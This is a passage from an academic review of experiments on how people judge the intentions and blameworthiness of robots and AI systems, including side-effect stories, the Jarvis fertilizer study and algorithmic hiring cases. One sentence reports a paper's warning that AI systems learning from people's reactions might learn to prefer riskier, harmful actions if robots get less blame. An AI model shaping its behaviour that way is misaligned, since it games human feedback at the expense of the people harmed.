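| Experiment A: android gap minus humanoid gap | | | 0.2 | .69 |
| Experiment B: android | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | below .001 |
| Experiment B: humanoid | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 | .58 |
| Experiment B: android gap minus humanoid gap | | | 1.6 | .002 |

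In both experiments, the effect was significant at the usual .05 threshold for the android but not for the humanoid. However, people treated the two robots almost the same in experiment A, and only experiment B gives good reason to think that people judge them differently.

What separates the two experiments is a test of the difference between the differences:

(android harm − android help) − (humanoid harm − humanoid help).

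Statisticians call this quantity the interaction between agent type and side effect. In experiment A it is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.2. That interval includes both zero and differences larger than the android's whole gap, so experiment A is too small to show whether people treat the robots differently or alike.

Most experiments are too small to test whether the gap between harm and help stories differs between two agents. The comparison uses four averages instead of two, and each adds chance variation, so with groups of the same size the standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single gap. The difference between the two agents' gaps is also often smaller than the gap itself. If it is half the size of one agent's gap, an experiment needs eight times as many people in each group to detect it as reliably as that gap.

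The opposite mistake is to conclude that people judge two agents alike because the effect is significant for both. In Thellman and colleagues' kitchen experiment, students rated good behavior as significantly more intentional than bad behavior for both the person and the robot. But the gap was about 2.5 points for the person and 1.7 for the robot. The difference of roughly 0.8 is about three times the standard error implied by the published test results, so people may well have distinguished between the agents. This is a rough calculation that treats each student's four pairs of ratings as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

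Some experiments on machines do test whether an effect differs between kinds of agent. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found no sign that an agent's knowledge affected ratings of wrongness differently for individual humans, groups and robots (p = .575). *The AI Double Standard* (2024) compared immoral acts with morally neutral ones, performed by either a chatbot or a human. An immoral act raised ratings of negative moral agency, roughly the capacity to do wrong, more for the chatbot than for the human. But ratings of positive moral agency (the capacity to do good) and of how much moral concern the agent deserves fell more for the human. Which agent's ratings change more therefore depends on the question, and the same might be true when people read about a robot's side effects. However, this study did not use stories about side effects, and it compared immoral acts with neutral acts rather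 than helpful ones.

The test can show that the gap is smaller for one robot, but not whether people found that robot's harm less intentional or its help more intentional. The four averages are needed to tell which.

### Stories that give the robot thoughts

*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments that compared a human with a robot and varied how the story described them. Some stories contained mentalistic descriptions, which are words that give the agent thoughts or attitudes, such as "knows" or "does not care". The chairman story uses many such words.

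Given these descriptions, participants rated the human as acting more intentionally, and as more morally responsible, when the result was bad than when it was good. They also rated the robot as more responsible when the result was bad, but rated its actions as about equally intentional in both cases.

People seem to hold a robot responsible for harm without thinking that it meant the harm any more than it would have meant a benefit. If so, that is a problem for the idea that people say "intentionally" in order to condemn, since ratings of intention and responsibility should then rise together. But as with the comparison between agents, a significant gap on the responsibility question and no significant gap on the intention question do not establish that the gaps differ in size. That would require testing the two gaps against each other, preferably in the human stories as well.

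The word "responsible" also makes the answers harder to interpret. A participant may call a robot responsible for damage simply because the robot caused it, just as a faulty valve might be called responsible for a flood. The question also means something different when the result is good, because people do not usually ask who is morally responsible for a pleasant surprise. The gap in responsibility could therefore arise partly because participants found the question more natural after a bad result. The researchers later clarified the question, and participants then answered in terms of praise and blame.

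Responsibility ratings also depended on what participants saw before the story. Participants who first read a description of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that researchers use to study cognition, held the robot more responsible for bad results than for good ones, as they did with a human. Among those who first saw pictures of a humanoid robot, there was no detectable difference in the robot's responsibility between good and bad results. In both groups, ratings of the robot's intention did not differ between good and bad results.

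A likely reason is that readers who see no picture imagine the robot as partly human. Thellman and colleagues used pictures because they feared this, and they still had to exclude a participant who overlooked the picture of the robot and rated Ellis as a person. A story in which a robot knows things and doesn't care about them encourages readers to imagine a person, while a picture of a machine counteracts that impression. If that is right, some of the responsibility people assign to a robot in a written story is a response to the human traits they have imagined. However, the contrast between text and pictures again rests on one gap being significant and the other not, so it is promising but not established.

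Reading the stories with mentalistic descriptions made participants more inclined to take the intentional stance toward the robot, that is, to treat it as having a mind. They still did not rate its harm as more intentional than its help. The shift in stance makes this result more puzzling, because it might have been expected to produce the side-effect effect. The shift may have been too small to matter, or people may not expect a robot to care about anything, which Pettit and Knobe's account allows.

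### Taking the thoughts out again

When the researchers removed the mentalistic descriptions, the pattern reversed, and participants rated good results as more intentional than bad ones for both the robot and the human. Judgments of responsibility also reversed once the question was clearer, and agents got more praise for good results than blame for bad ones. It no longer mattered whether participants had first read about the robot or seen pictures of it.

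The human was affected as well, so the finding is more about stories than about robots. It also differs greatly from what the chairman experiment found.

*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* suggests that people fall back on charitable explanations when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind. In an invented example, a delivery robot knows that a new route will flatten a flower bed, does not care, and takes the route. If the story said only that the robot took a new route and flattened a flower bed, most people would probably think it was an accident. If the robot instead watered the flower bed on its way, and the story did not mention that it didn't care, readers could suppose that it was trying to water the flowers. Leaving out the robot's indifference therefore makes the harm look less intentional and the help look more intentional.

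The kitchen experiment supports this account. Its one-line descriptions contained almost nothing about what Ellis knew or wanted, and students rated the good behaviors as more intentional than the bad ones for both the person and the robot. The two experiments used different materials and questions, but both suggest that people judge this way when they know only the behavior and its result.

If the charitable explanation is right, readers of the shorter stories took the harm for an accident and the help for a goal. In that case they were not judging a side effect in either version, so the reversed pattern is not a reversed side-effect effect.

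Michael and Szigeti's story about the company ACME had no remark about not caring, and the usual gap still appeared. Removing the indifference therefore does not reverse the effect by itself, at least for a company. The reversal for robots is more likely due to the missing mention of foresight, since readers of ACME's story knew that the company had data predicting the result. If so, adding one sentence saying that the robot had predicted the damage might restore the usual pattern.

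How people interpret the question may also affect their answers. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020), which reports four experiments, argues that people take a question about intentionally helping literally, as a question about what the agent was trying to do, but interpret a question about intentionally harming differently. In the original story, the chairman's "I don't care" makes it plain that he was not trying to help. Without that remark, he might have been, so ratings for help can rise even if nobody has changed their mind about what "intentionally" means.

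People may also enjoy giving credit. The psychologist Cory Clark argues that a wish to praise can influence judgments of intention, just as a wish to blame can. An agent that never says it doesn't care is easier to praise than the chairman. A wish to praise would explain why ratings of praise and intention were both higher for good results. It explains less well why bad results should seem unintentional, so charity toward the agent would still have to be part of the explanation.

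### How far the results conflict

The findings about intention fit together better than their headlines suggest:

| Stories | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Office decisions (Kegel and Ghanem) | Harm rated more intentional | Android: harm rated more intentional. Humanoid: no effect |
| Side effects with mentalistic descriptions (*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*) | Harm rated more intentional | No difference |
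| The same project, without mentalistic descriptions | Good results rated more intentional | Good results rated more intentional |
| Everyday kitchen behavior, not side effects (Thellman and colleagues) | Good behavior rated more intentional | Good behavior rated more intentional |

The robot in the experiments on mentalistic descriptions was a humanoid. Apart from the android, the first two rows show the same pattern. Harm seemed more intentional than help when a human was responsible, but no gap was detected for a humanoid robot. Two research groups found this pattern with different stories, which makes a real difference between humans and humanoids more believable than either result would alone. However, the results would also agree if the experiments were too small to detect a modest gap for a robot. A published estimate of how much the gaps differ would strengthen the evidence.

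The android result is the main new finding. None of the other experiments tested an android, so they don't contradict it, but for now it is a single result. It fits with the effect of pictures on judgments of responsibility, since in both cases people treated the robot more like a human when nothing reminded them that it was a machine.

The stories without mentalistic descriptions are harder to reconcile with the older research on people. On their own, they would suggest that the side-effect effect is reversed in humans. If an experimenter wrote only the robot story neutrally, because "the robot doesn't care" sounds odd, the wording alone could account for a missing or reversed effect. Matching the wording also creates a problem, because a sentence such as "I don't care at all about harming the environment" is ordinary callousness from a chairman, but from a robot it may strike readers as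 a joke, a malfunction or a line written by a programmer.

A story avoids the problem if the agent foresees the harm but states no attitude to it. A robot can have a sensor reading or a forecast without seeming to have feelings about it, and a human can have the same forecast. The experimenter can then remove the forecast from the story to see how much the judgment depended on it.

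## Stories that vary whether the robot knew

*Guilty Artificial Minds*, by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, reports an experiment with roughly this kind of story, in which the agent may foresee the harm but expresses no attitude to it. Half of the participants read that the agent knew about a harmful side effect, and the other half read that it did not. The experiment can show how much the blame people give a robot depends on what they think it knew, but not whether the side-effect effect appears for robots, because there was no version with a helpful side effect.

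### The fertilizer story

A farming company called Shill & Co. puts Jarvis in charge of its potato fields. Jarvis starts using a new fertilizer to increase the yield, and it pollutes the local groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence. Participants read either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or did not know. In the harm version, a dry season leaves the fertilizer undiluted and many people suffer serious health problems. In the no-harm version, heavy rain dilutes it and nobody falls ill.

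The twelve stories combined three agents, two states of knowledge and two outcomes. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds, which left 513 people, or about 43 per story. Each person read one story and gave four ratings from 1 to 7: how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, how much they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and how much they agreed that he wanted to.

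Stuart and Kneer describe this as a case of recklessness, in which an agent knowingly runs a risk. That description fits the illness, which depends on the weather. But participants read as fact that the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater, so when Jarvis knows this, Jarvis foresees the pollution as certain. The pollution is therefore a foreseen side effect, like the harm the chairman causes.

The robot was also rather like a person. The main text describes it as a robot "which can make its own decisions", but the materials in the appendix have "who can take his own decisions", and the rating questions call the robot "he". It also shares the name Jarvis with the talking AI in the *Iron Man* films. An earlier preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds* suggests that participants may have imagined a futuristic, human-like machine, and proposes repeating the experiment with an AI that is only a box.

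### What knowledge changed

Stuart and Kneer report the size of each effect as a partial eta squared, which is the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 to 1, and they call values below .06 small.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame | "Knew" | "Wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | .189 | .219 | .574 | .132 |
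| Agent type | .001 | .038 | .009 | .006 |
| Whether people fell ill | .018 | .002 | .002 | below .001 |
| Agent type combined with illness (interaction) | .025 | .040 | .009 | .003 |

Knowledge had by far the largest effect on both moral judgments. Average wrongness ratings for the human, the company and the robot were all above the midpoint of the scale when Jarvis knew about the pollution, and all below it when he did not. Whether Jarvis was a person or a machine made no detectable difference to how wrong the action seemed (p = .758).

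Agent type did have a small effect on blame. People blamed the company about as much as the human, which fits Michael and Szigeti's finding that people readily blame companies. They blamed the robot somewhat less, but when it knew about the pollution, its average blame rating was still above the midpoint. The prediction in the preprint was that the human would get the most blame, the company less and the robot least, and only the last part was right.

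Participants did not think that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater. They were more inclined to think so if he knew about the pollution, but the average rating was below the midpoint for every agent in every story. So people can blame a robot for harm without thinking it was malicious, just as they can with a human. Participants also rated whether robots are fascinating, worrying, likeable and overrated, and their answers had no detectable relation to how much they blamed Jarvis.

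Other research has also found that people blame humans and machines in similar ways. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and the difference was not detectably larger for humans than for machines.

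### A missing result about intention

The preprint lists a fifth statement for participants to rate, that Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater". This is the closest the experiment comes to Knobe's question about the chairman, but the preprint doesn't report the ratings. Its results section covers wrongness, blame, knowledge and desire, and the five tables in its appendix cover the same four ratings and a separate test of wording. The published version omits the statement from its list of questions and its tables of correlations.

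Neither version explains why. Stuart and Kneer may have cut the question for space, or may never have put it to participants.

The experiment is good evidence about knowledge and blame, but it does not show whether people think a robot pollutes intentionally. Readers cannot infer this from the other ratings because, as with the chairman, participants could have called the pollution intentional even if they thought the robot did not want it.

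### Whether participants meant that the robot knew

People often use mental words loosely about machines, so agreeing that a robot "knew" something may not mean much. To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and had them rate their agreement with four statements on a single screen: Jarvis knew that he would pollute the groundwater, he "knew" it (in quotation marks), he had information that he would, and he was aware that he would. If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or the more cautious "had information" for the robot but not for the human.

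The differences between the four wordings were small and did not detectably depend on the agent (p = .390). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to robots.

The test is clever, but it does not establish much. Participants had just read "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing that he knew may only show that they had read the story carefully. Stuart and Kneer treat the story's large effect on knowledge ratings as a check that the manipulation had worked. If asked whether the dragon in a fairy tale knew about the treasure, people would say yes without putting "knew" in quotation marks or believing in dragons. The preprint considers the idea that people understand AI as they understand fictional characters, and replies that participants would then have switched to a metaphorical wording. But readers answering a question about a story have no reason to switch.

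The four statements also don't exclude one another. Anyone who knows something has information about it, so a person who thinks the robot literally knew should agree both that it knew and that it had information. Someone using both expressions loosely might do the same. In the robot stories, ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks correlated at .97, higher than the .91 correlation between ratings of the plain "knew" statement on this screen and the previous one. The ratings agree partly because the story told half of the participants that Jarvis knew and the other half that he did not. Even so, many people probably read the two versions as the same question.

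The published table also gives one degree of freedom for the comparison of four wordings, which would normally have three (roughly, the number of separate differences it can detect). This may reflect a cautious statistical correction, which would do no harm. Or the test may have been only for a steady rise or fall across the four statements in the order listed, in which case it could have missed a preference for "had information" alone.

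Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, describes ten attitudes that people could have when they say the same thing about an AI's mind. At one end are attitudes that involve no belief, such as giving the answer that a survey seems to expect. Someone may also accept a claim, using it as a premise without judging it to be true. Others believe the claim, and at the far end are delusions. Peters focuses on consciousness in chatbots but says that much of the discussion applies to other human-like descriptions of AI. A participant who accepts for the sake of the story that Jarvis knew, and blames him on that basis, would give the same ratings as one who believes that robots know things.

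Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, similarly criticizes research on robots for often inferring people's beliefs too directly from their questionnaire choices.

Few people say that robots have minds when researchers ask them outright. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, gave 66 Swedish speakers a choice of three positions. The statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions was chosen by 47 participants (71%), while 16 said they did not know and 3 said that robots have them. Jarvis is a fictional robot, so it is more relevant whether people think robots could have thoughts and intentions in principle. When asked this, 34 said no, 20 did not know and 12 said yes. Participants then considered fifteen statements about thinking and minds, and 60 of the 66 kept their answer.

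This was a small pilot study, and having information about groundwater may seem to require less of a mind than having thoughts and intentions. But the result makes a purely literal reading of "Jarvis knew" harder to accept. A stronger test would replace "Jarvis knows this" with a description of the robot's data, then make participants choose between saying that the robot really knew and that it only behaved as though it did.

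### Similar ratings and equal ratings

Stuart and Kneer conclude that participants ascribed a guilty mind to the human, the company and the robot to much the same degree. Their evidence is that ratings of knowledge (p = .103) and desire (p = .227) did not differ significantly between the agents, but this does not prove that there was no difference.

To support a claim that ratings are equal, researchers first have to choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as half a point on the seven-point scale. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If it does, the ratings are equal for practical purposes. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.9, the difference is not significant, but the ratings may still be almost a point apart. *Guilty Artificial Minds* does not include such a test.

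The paper plots its averages without printing the numbers, so the margins of error can only be estimated roughly. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8, then with around 170 readers per agent, the margin of error on the overall difference between the human and the robot is about 0.4 points. A big overall difference in how wrong the action seemed is therefore unlikely. For a single story, with about 43 readers per agent, the margin is nearly 0.8 points, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

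Averaging over the stories can also hide differences. In the story most like a real accident, where Jarvis knows about the pollution and people fall ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge significantly lower than the human's (p = .027), although both groups had read that Jarvis knew. The ratings showed no sign of a difference when nobody fell ill (p = .910). With so many comparisons, one result at .027 is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to call the knowledge ratings equal. Knowledge may also have affected blame a little differently for different agents (p = .058).

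### Less blame when people fall ill

People usually get more blame when the same decision leads to a worse result. In the stories where Jarvis did not know about the pollution, the human and the company got more blame if people fell ill than if nobody did (p < .035 for both). But the robot got *less* blame when people fell ill, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

The evidence for the drop in the robot's blame is weak. The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when the robot did not know (p = .078). Combining the two results gives a p-value of roughly .008, but that overstates the evidence because Stuart and Kneer did not predict the effect. They noticed it among many comparisons and called it astonishing.

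They also report a much stronger result, that the effect of the outcome on blame depended on the agent (p < .001). They attribute this entirely to the robot, but illness also raised blame for the human and the company when those two did not know about the pollution. That increase would help to produce the same result even if the robot's blame had not changed.

The evidence is stronger that the robot got less blame than the human or the company when people fell ill, because all of those comparisons had p-values below .007. *The AI Double Standard* reports this finding in its summary of earlier research. It differs from the inverse outcome effect, which compares a robot whose fertilizer made people ill with one whose fertilizer did not.

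Stuart and Kneer favor an explanation based on the responsibility gap. In their view, when people are hurt, participants want someone to answer for it, so they hold back from blaming the robot to make clear that the search for a responsible human must go on. When nobody is hurt, participants don't have this need and blame a robot as freely as a human. The last part doesn't quite match the results, because when Jarvis knew about the pollution and nobody fell ill, participants still blamed the robot less than the human and the company (p below .039).

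The preprint offers two further explanations. People may use blame to teach, addressing the robot after a near miss so that it behaves better next time, but addressing the human after a disaster because they see the human's decision as the real cause. Or they may use blame to make an example of someone, and publicly unplugging a robot would not deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer point out that the second explanation doesn't account for why the robot got so much blame when no harm occurred.

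All these explanations assume that people shift their attention from the robot to a human, but the experiment asked only about Jarvis. The employee also works for Shill & Co., but participants did not blame him less when people fell ill. So if participants shift their attention to whoever is in charge, they must do so mainly when the agent is a machine.

The effect did not reappear in the next experiment. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a similar fertilizer story with robots of differing sophistication. Whether people in the story fell ill did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the robot (p = .418). Every participant read about a robot, so about 170 people read each outcome, compared with about 90 per outcome for the robot stories in the first experiment. The new experiment therefore had a better chance of detecting the effect.

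The second experiment differed from the first in that the chance of pollution was 20% and participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved "for using the new fertilizer", a wording that may have drawn their attention to the decision and away from its result. The inverse outcome effect might depend on such details, but it may well have been a chance finding. The final version of *Guilty Artificial Minds*, which appeared later the same year, calls for more research on the effect without mentioning that it was absent from the second experiment.

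The paper also warns that AI systems that learn from people's reactions might learn to prefer riskier actions if a robot gets less blame when it hurts someone. That would be a serious problem, but only if the effect is real.

### Whether blaming a robot is a mistake

Stuart and Kneer regard blaming a robot as an error, which they try to explain with their "Slippery Slope" hypothesis. They propose that people first notice, correctly, that the robot pursues goals, and then take the intentional stance because it is easier than working out how the robot's software operates. Saying that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes is harmless shorthand, but if the car hits someone, the same way of thinking makes it natural to judge the car as if it were a person.

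The hypothesis has two versions. In the moderate version, people quickly and automatically see the robot as a moral agent, but would take this back on reflection because they don't really believe it has mental states. In the strong version, taking the intentional stance leads people to consciously believe that the robot knows and wants things, and they then readily blame it. Stuart and Kneer favor the strong version because participants did not fall back on saying the robot merely "had information".

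That conclusion depends on the wording test, which offered participants other words but did not ask them to reflect on whether a robot can know anything. The Swedish survey did ask people to reflect on thinking and minds, and most of them denied that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, both before reflecting and, presumably, afterwards. If the same people would also blame Jarvis for what he "knew", the moderate version would look more plausible. Fiala, Arico and Nichols argue in *You, Robot* that people attribute mental states to robots through the same two processes, one fast and one slow, that they use for everything else. Such a system could produce this kind of conflict between quick and considered judgments.

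Stuart and Kneer also did not test the first step of the slope, because they did not measure whether participants took the intentional stance. Blame rose with the robot's knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would rise in the same way if people simply judged the story they had read.

Whether blaming a robot is an error depends on what blame is. A traffic jam can make someone late without being blameworthy. Some philosophers hold that blaming someone means judging that they showed ill will, while others say it involves resentment or indignation. Miranda Fricker thinks the main purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. On any of these views, a robot looks like the wrong target. *Who is responsible?* (2025) adds a moral objection, that blaming a robot can be a form of scapegoating, or knowingly misplacing blame. The paper quotes the philosopher Dina Babushkina's view that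 robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best" and do not free humans from blame.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, disagree. They defend only a limited kind of blameworthiness, which philosophers call attributability. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct reveals something about it that makes disapproval fitting. Someone who steps on your foot because they were pushed reveals nothing bad about themselves, but someone who does it to hurt you reveals cruelty. Disapproving of the cruelty need not involve resentment, and it does not imply that the person deserves punishment.

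Altehenger and colleagues' main example is a taxi driver called Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow street. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. A self-driving taxi called Tesber with the same goal and information does the same thing. Travis has nothing against the man, but he is blameworthy because he doesn't care whether the man lives. They ask why the same should not be true of Tesber.

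An obvious objection is that a machine can be indifferent only metaphorically. Their reply uses a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. In this theory, an agent is blameworthy if its lack of a desire for something good or right explains what it did. Tesber would therefore be blameworthy if it can have desires, lacks the relevant one, and ran the man over because of that lack.

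Most leading theories of desire seem to allow that machines can have them. Functionalists hold that a desire is a disposition to do whatever one thinks will bring about some result, or a state whose function is to cause such actions. Tesber's pursuit of profit fits both descriptions. Another theory identifies desires with the workings of a reward-based learning system, which many AI systems have. Only the view that desires are dispositions to have feelings creates a serious difficulty, and Altehenger and colleagues consider it an open question whether a machine could have such dispositions.

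Tesber's only desire on the road is for profit, so it has no desire to avoid killing people. This lack explains the death only if Tesber could easily have had the desire and would then have acted differently. Similarly, crops can fail because rain did not come, but not because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth. Engineers could easily have given Tesber the desire, and it would then have stopped. On this theory, a dog or a toddler is not to blame for lacking the desire, because neither could easily have had it.

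This argument challenges the first step of the Slippery Slope hypothesis. Stuart and Kneer think people are wrong to infer mental states from a robot's pursuit of goals. On a functionalist theory, having a desire is largely a matter of pursuing goals in the right way, so the inference may be sound. The argument also applies to the hypothetical factory machine that gives pollution a weight of zero. That machine does not directly intend the pollution, but if it can predict the damage and its engineers could easily have given pollution a negative weight, the zero weight may be what makes the machine blameworthy.

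Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot can't be responsible because engineers gave it its character, much as a manipulator might implant desires in a person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a person may still be ruthless even if a terrible childhood, or manipulation by evil neuroscientists, made them so. The origin of their ruthlessness might make it unfair to punish them, but disapproval would still be appropriate.

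This is a good reply for the limited kind of blame they have in mind. The comparison with toddlers is less convincing. Tesber qualifies for blame because its engineers could easily have made it better, which seems to reflect more on the engineers than on Tesber. The argument doesn't excuse the engineers, however, and Altehenger and colleagues say their view doesn't change the need for safety incentives and compensation.

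Whether Stuart and Kneer's participants made a mistake therefore depends on what they meant by their ratings. A participant who gave the robot a 5 for blame may have disapproved of a machine that put the potato harvest ahead of people's drinking water, or may have felt that the robot deserved to suffer for it. The desire-based argument could justify the disapproval, but it does not defend the feeling that the robot deserved to suffer. Answers to the question "How much blame, if any, does Jarvis deserve?" cannot show which of these a participant meant.

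## Judgments of failures modelled on real AI systems

The fertilizer story in *Guilty Artificial Minds* made clear whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, but news reports of real AI failures are rarely that clear. When a photo app tags pictures of Black people as gorillas, or a hiring tool marks women down, readers have to decide for themselves whether the system intended anything by it. Psychologists have turned several of these incidents into vignettes, usually without mentioning what the system could predict or what its attitude was.

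Modelling the stories on real AI failures makes them realistic, but it also makes the harms hard to classify. A wrong photo label is probably an accident, since nothing suggests that the software predicted it. A low score for a woman's application could be an accident, a side effect or a means of picking candidates who resemble past employees. Few of these studies can show which interpretation participants had in mind.

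### Whether people supply an intention

*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used stories of seven events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. The study varied whether the story contained a moral violation and whether it explained the AI's algorithm. When the story contained a violation, only 43.5% of participants were sure that one had occurred. On average, participants attributed moderate awareness and intentionality to the AI. They rated the AI's conduct as more wrong when there was a violation, but did not rate the conduct of the organization, the programmer or the users as more wrong.

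Explaining the algorithm made people more likely to report a violation. It also "marginally" increased their perception that the AI had a mind, which normally means the result just missed statistical significance. People who saw more of a mind in the AI also attributed more intention and wrongness to it, but that correlation does not show that explaining an algorithm makes its results look intended. The study predates ChatGPT, and people may now have different ideas of what an AI can do.

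Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) later compared an algorithm directly with a person in the experiments reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They based their story on a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it penalized women. In the story, either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gives each job application one to five stars, and systematically gives women fewer than men. In one study, 770 people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the specialist or algorithm "intended not to hire women". The average rating was 75 for the specialist and 54 for the algorithm.

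Many people therefore do attribute an intention to the algorithm, even though the story gives it no thoughts or wishes. They seem to have disagreed more about whether the algorithm intended anything than about whether the human specialist did. The standard deviation was 34 for the algorithm and 25 for the specialist. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so a good number of people must have rated the algorithm near one end or the other rather than near the average of 54.

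This seems to contradict *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021). They gave 5,904 Americans dozens of stories in which either a human or a machine did the same thing, and concluded that people see either a lot of intention or very little in humans, but a moderate amount in machines. However, they based this conclusion on the average ratings of each story, so the split is between kinds of story, not necessarily between people. Participants largely excused a human driver who hit someone while swerving to avoid a falling tree, and attributed plenty of intention to a manager who underpaid minority employees. The averages for machines were closer together.

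In the driving accidents, participants even attributed slightly more intention to the self-driving car than to the human driver. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a human's accident as misfortune and a machine's as an error. Both sets of findings could easily be right, because people may disagree sharply about whether a particular machine intended a particular harm even when their average rating is in the middle.

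### Bad conduct and good conduct

Most studies of realistic AI failures have no helpful version to compare with the harmful one. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared good and bad conduct, though with invented stories about real robots. Thirty German speakers spent half an hour learning about 18 humanoid robots from photographs and recordings. Six robots had negative stories (one reports children to the secret police), six had neutral ones (one assembles orders in a warehouse) and six had positive ones (one teaches social skills to people with autism). The researchers rotated the stories among the faces, so the robots' looks could not explain the results.

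Participants then rated each robot's behavior from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional). The average was −7.05, slightly on the mechanistic side. Negative stories raised the rating by 9.67 points compared with neutral ones (95% confidence interval 3.73 to 15.62). Positive stories raised it by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Maier and colleagues liken this to the way people judge each other, but they did not test the difference between the negative and positive stories. The difference is about 6.5 points, and the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 6, so it is probably real but could be very small.

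The team also recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes while they judged the robots' facial expressions. Negative stories strengthened the N170, a response typical of looking at faces, which appeared here between about 130 and 180 milliseconds after the picture. They also strengthened a later response linked to evaluation, but had no detectable effect on a third response, linked to quick emotional reactions, which negative information about people usually affects. The effect on the N170 was larger for robots that participants rated as more intentional (p = .045).

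Maier and colleagues conclude that people "literally see bad intentions" in a robot's face. The brain recordings support this less strongly than the phrase suggests, and the ordinary ratings remain the best evidence about intention. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger N170 could also mean that the brain was processing the robot's head more like a face and less like an object. The experiment also showed no human faces, so the contrast with humans relies on earlier studies.

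The harms these robots cause are also not side effects. Reporting children to the secret police is the robot's job, so people might call it intentional for the same reason they would call doing any job intentional. The result suggests that bad conduct makes a robot seem more like an agent with intentions, but it does not reproduce the chairman experiment.

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote harmful and helpful versions of their stories about hiring, university admissions, salaries and policing. An audit finds that a new manager or algorithm either discriminates against a minority or is fairer than the system it replaced. Participants tended to judge humans more harshly than machines for discriminating, and were more willing to promote humans for correcting discrimination. They also attributed more intention to the humans in both versions. The book compares humans with machines within each version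 but does not compare the two versions, so it leaves open whether people see a machine's unfairness as more intentional than its fairness.

Bigman and colleagues also tested a good outcome. They asked 211 people to evaluate the company, but did not ask about intention. A company that hired unusually many women got less credit if an algorithm had screened the applicants (42 out of 100) than if a specialist had (51). A company that hired unusually few women got slightly less criticism with an algorithm (54) than with a specialist (60). People would respond this way if they thought an algorithm had weaker motives, both to favour women and to discriminate against them. However, the "good" screener systematically rated women above men, and some participants may have considered that unfair too.

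None of these helpful versions establishes that the machine foresaw the good result. A closer match to the chairman would be an algorithm that is built only to fill vacancies quickly and forecasts that its method will raise or lower the number of women hired.

### How much outcomes matter

The best-known conclusion of Hidalgo and colleagues is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. It comes from a statistical model that predicts how wrong people will consider an action (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) they think it was, all on scales from 0 to 1:

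Humans: *W* = 0.182*H* − 0.163*I* + 0.513*HI* + a constant

Machines: *W* = 0.345*H* − 0.168*I* + 0.303*HI* + a constant

The product *HI* lets intention matter more when the harm is greater. At a harm rating of 0.8, raising the intention rating from 0.2 to 0.8 increases predicted wrongness by 0.15 for a human but only 0.04 for a machine. At an intention rating of 0.2, raising the harm rating from 0.2 to 0.8 increases predicted wrongness by 0.17 for a human and 0.24 for a machine. Harm therefore matters a good deal in judgments of humans too, and the slogan exaggerates a difference of degree.

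*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) found the same difference among 625 people in the United Kingdom, using nine stories about a character called Alice. When Alice was a machine, describing her as able to plan and act brought people's judgments of her closer to their judgments of a human, while describing her as able to feel did not. The emphasis on outcomes in judging machines can therefore vary with how the machine is described.

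This seems to clash with *Guilty Artificial Minds*, where the illness had little effect on judgments of wrongness or blame, but the two designs measure different things. Stuart and Kneer changed one outcome in one story, and participants may have thought that polluting the groundwater was harmful even if nobody fell ill. The model of Hidalgo and colleagues covers a far wider range of harm, from playing the wrong national anthem to fatal accidents.

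The model also uses three ratings from the same person. Someone may rate an action as harmful because they disapprove of it, so the harm rating may partly reflect the judgment it is supposed to predict. Hidalgo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" to treat harm and intention as independent of the agent, because both ratings change when a machine replaces the human.

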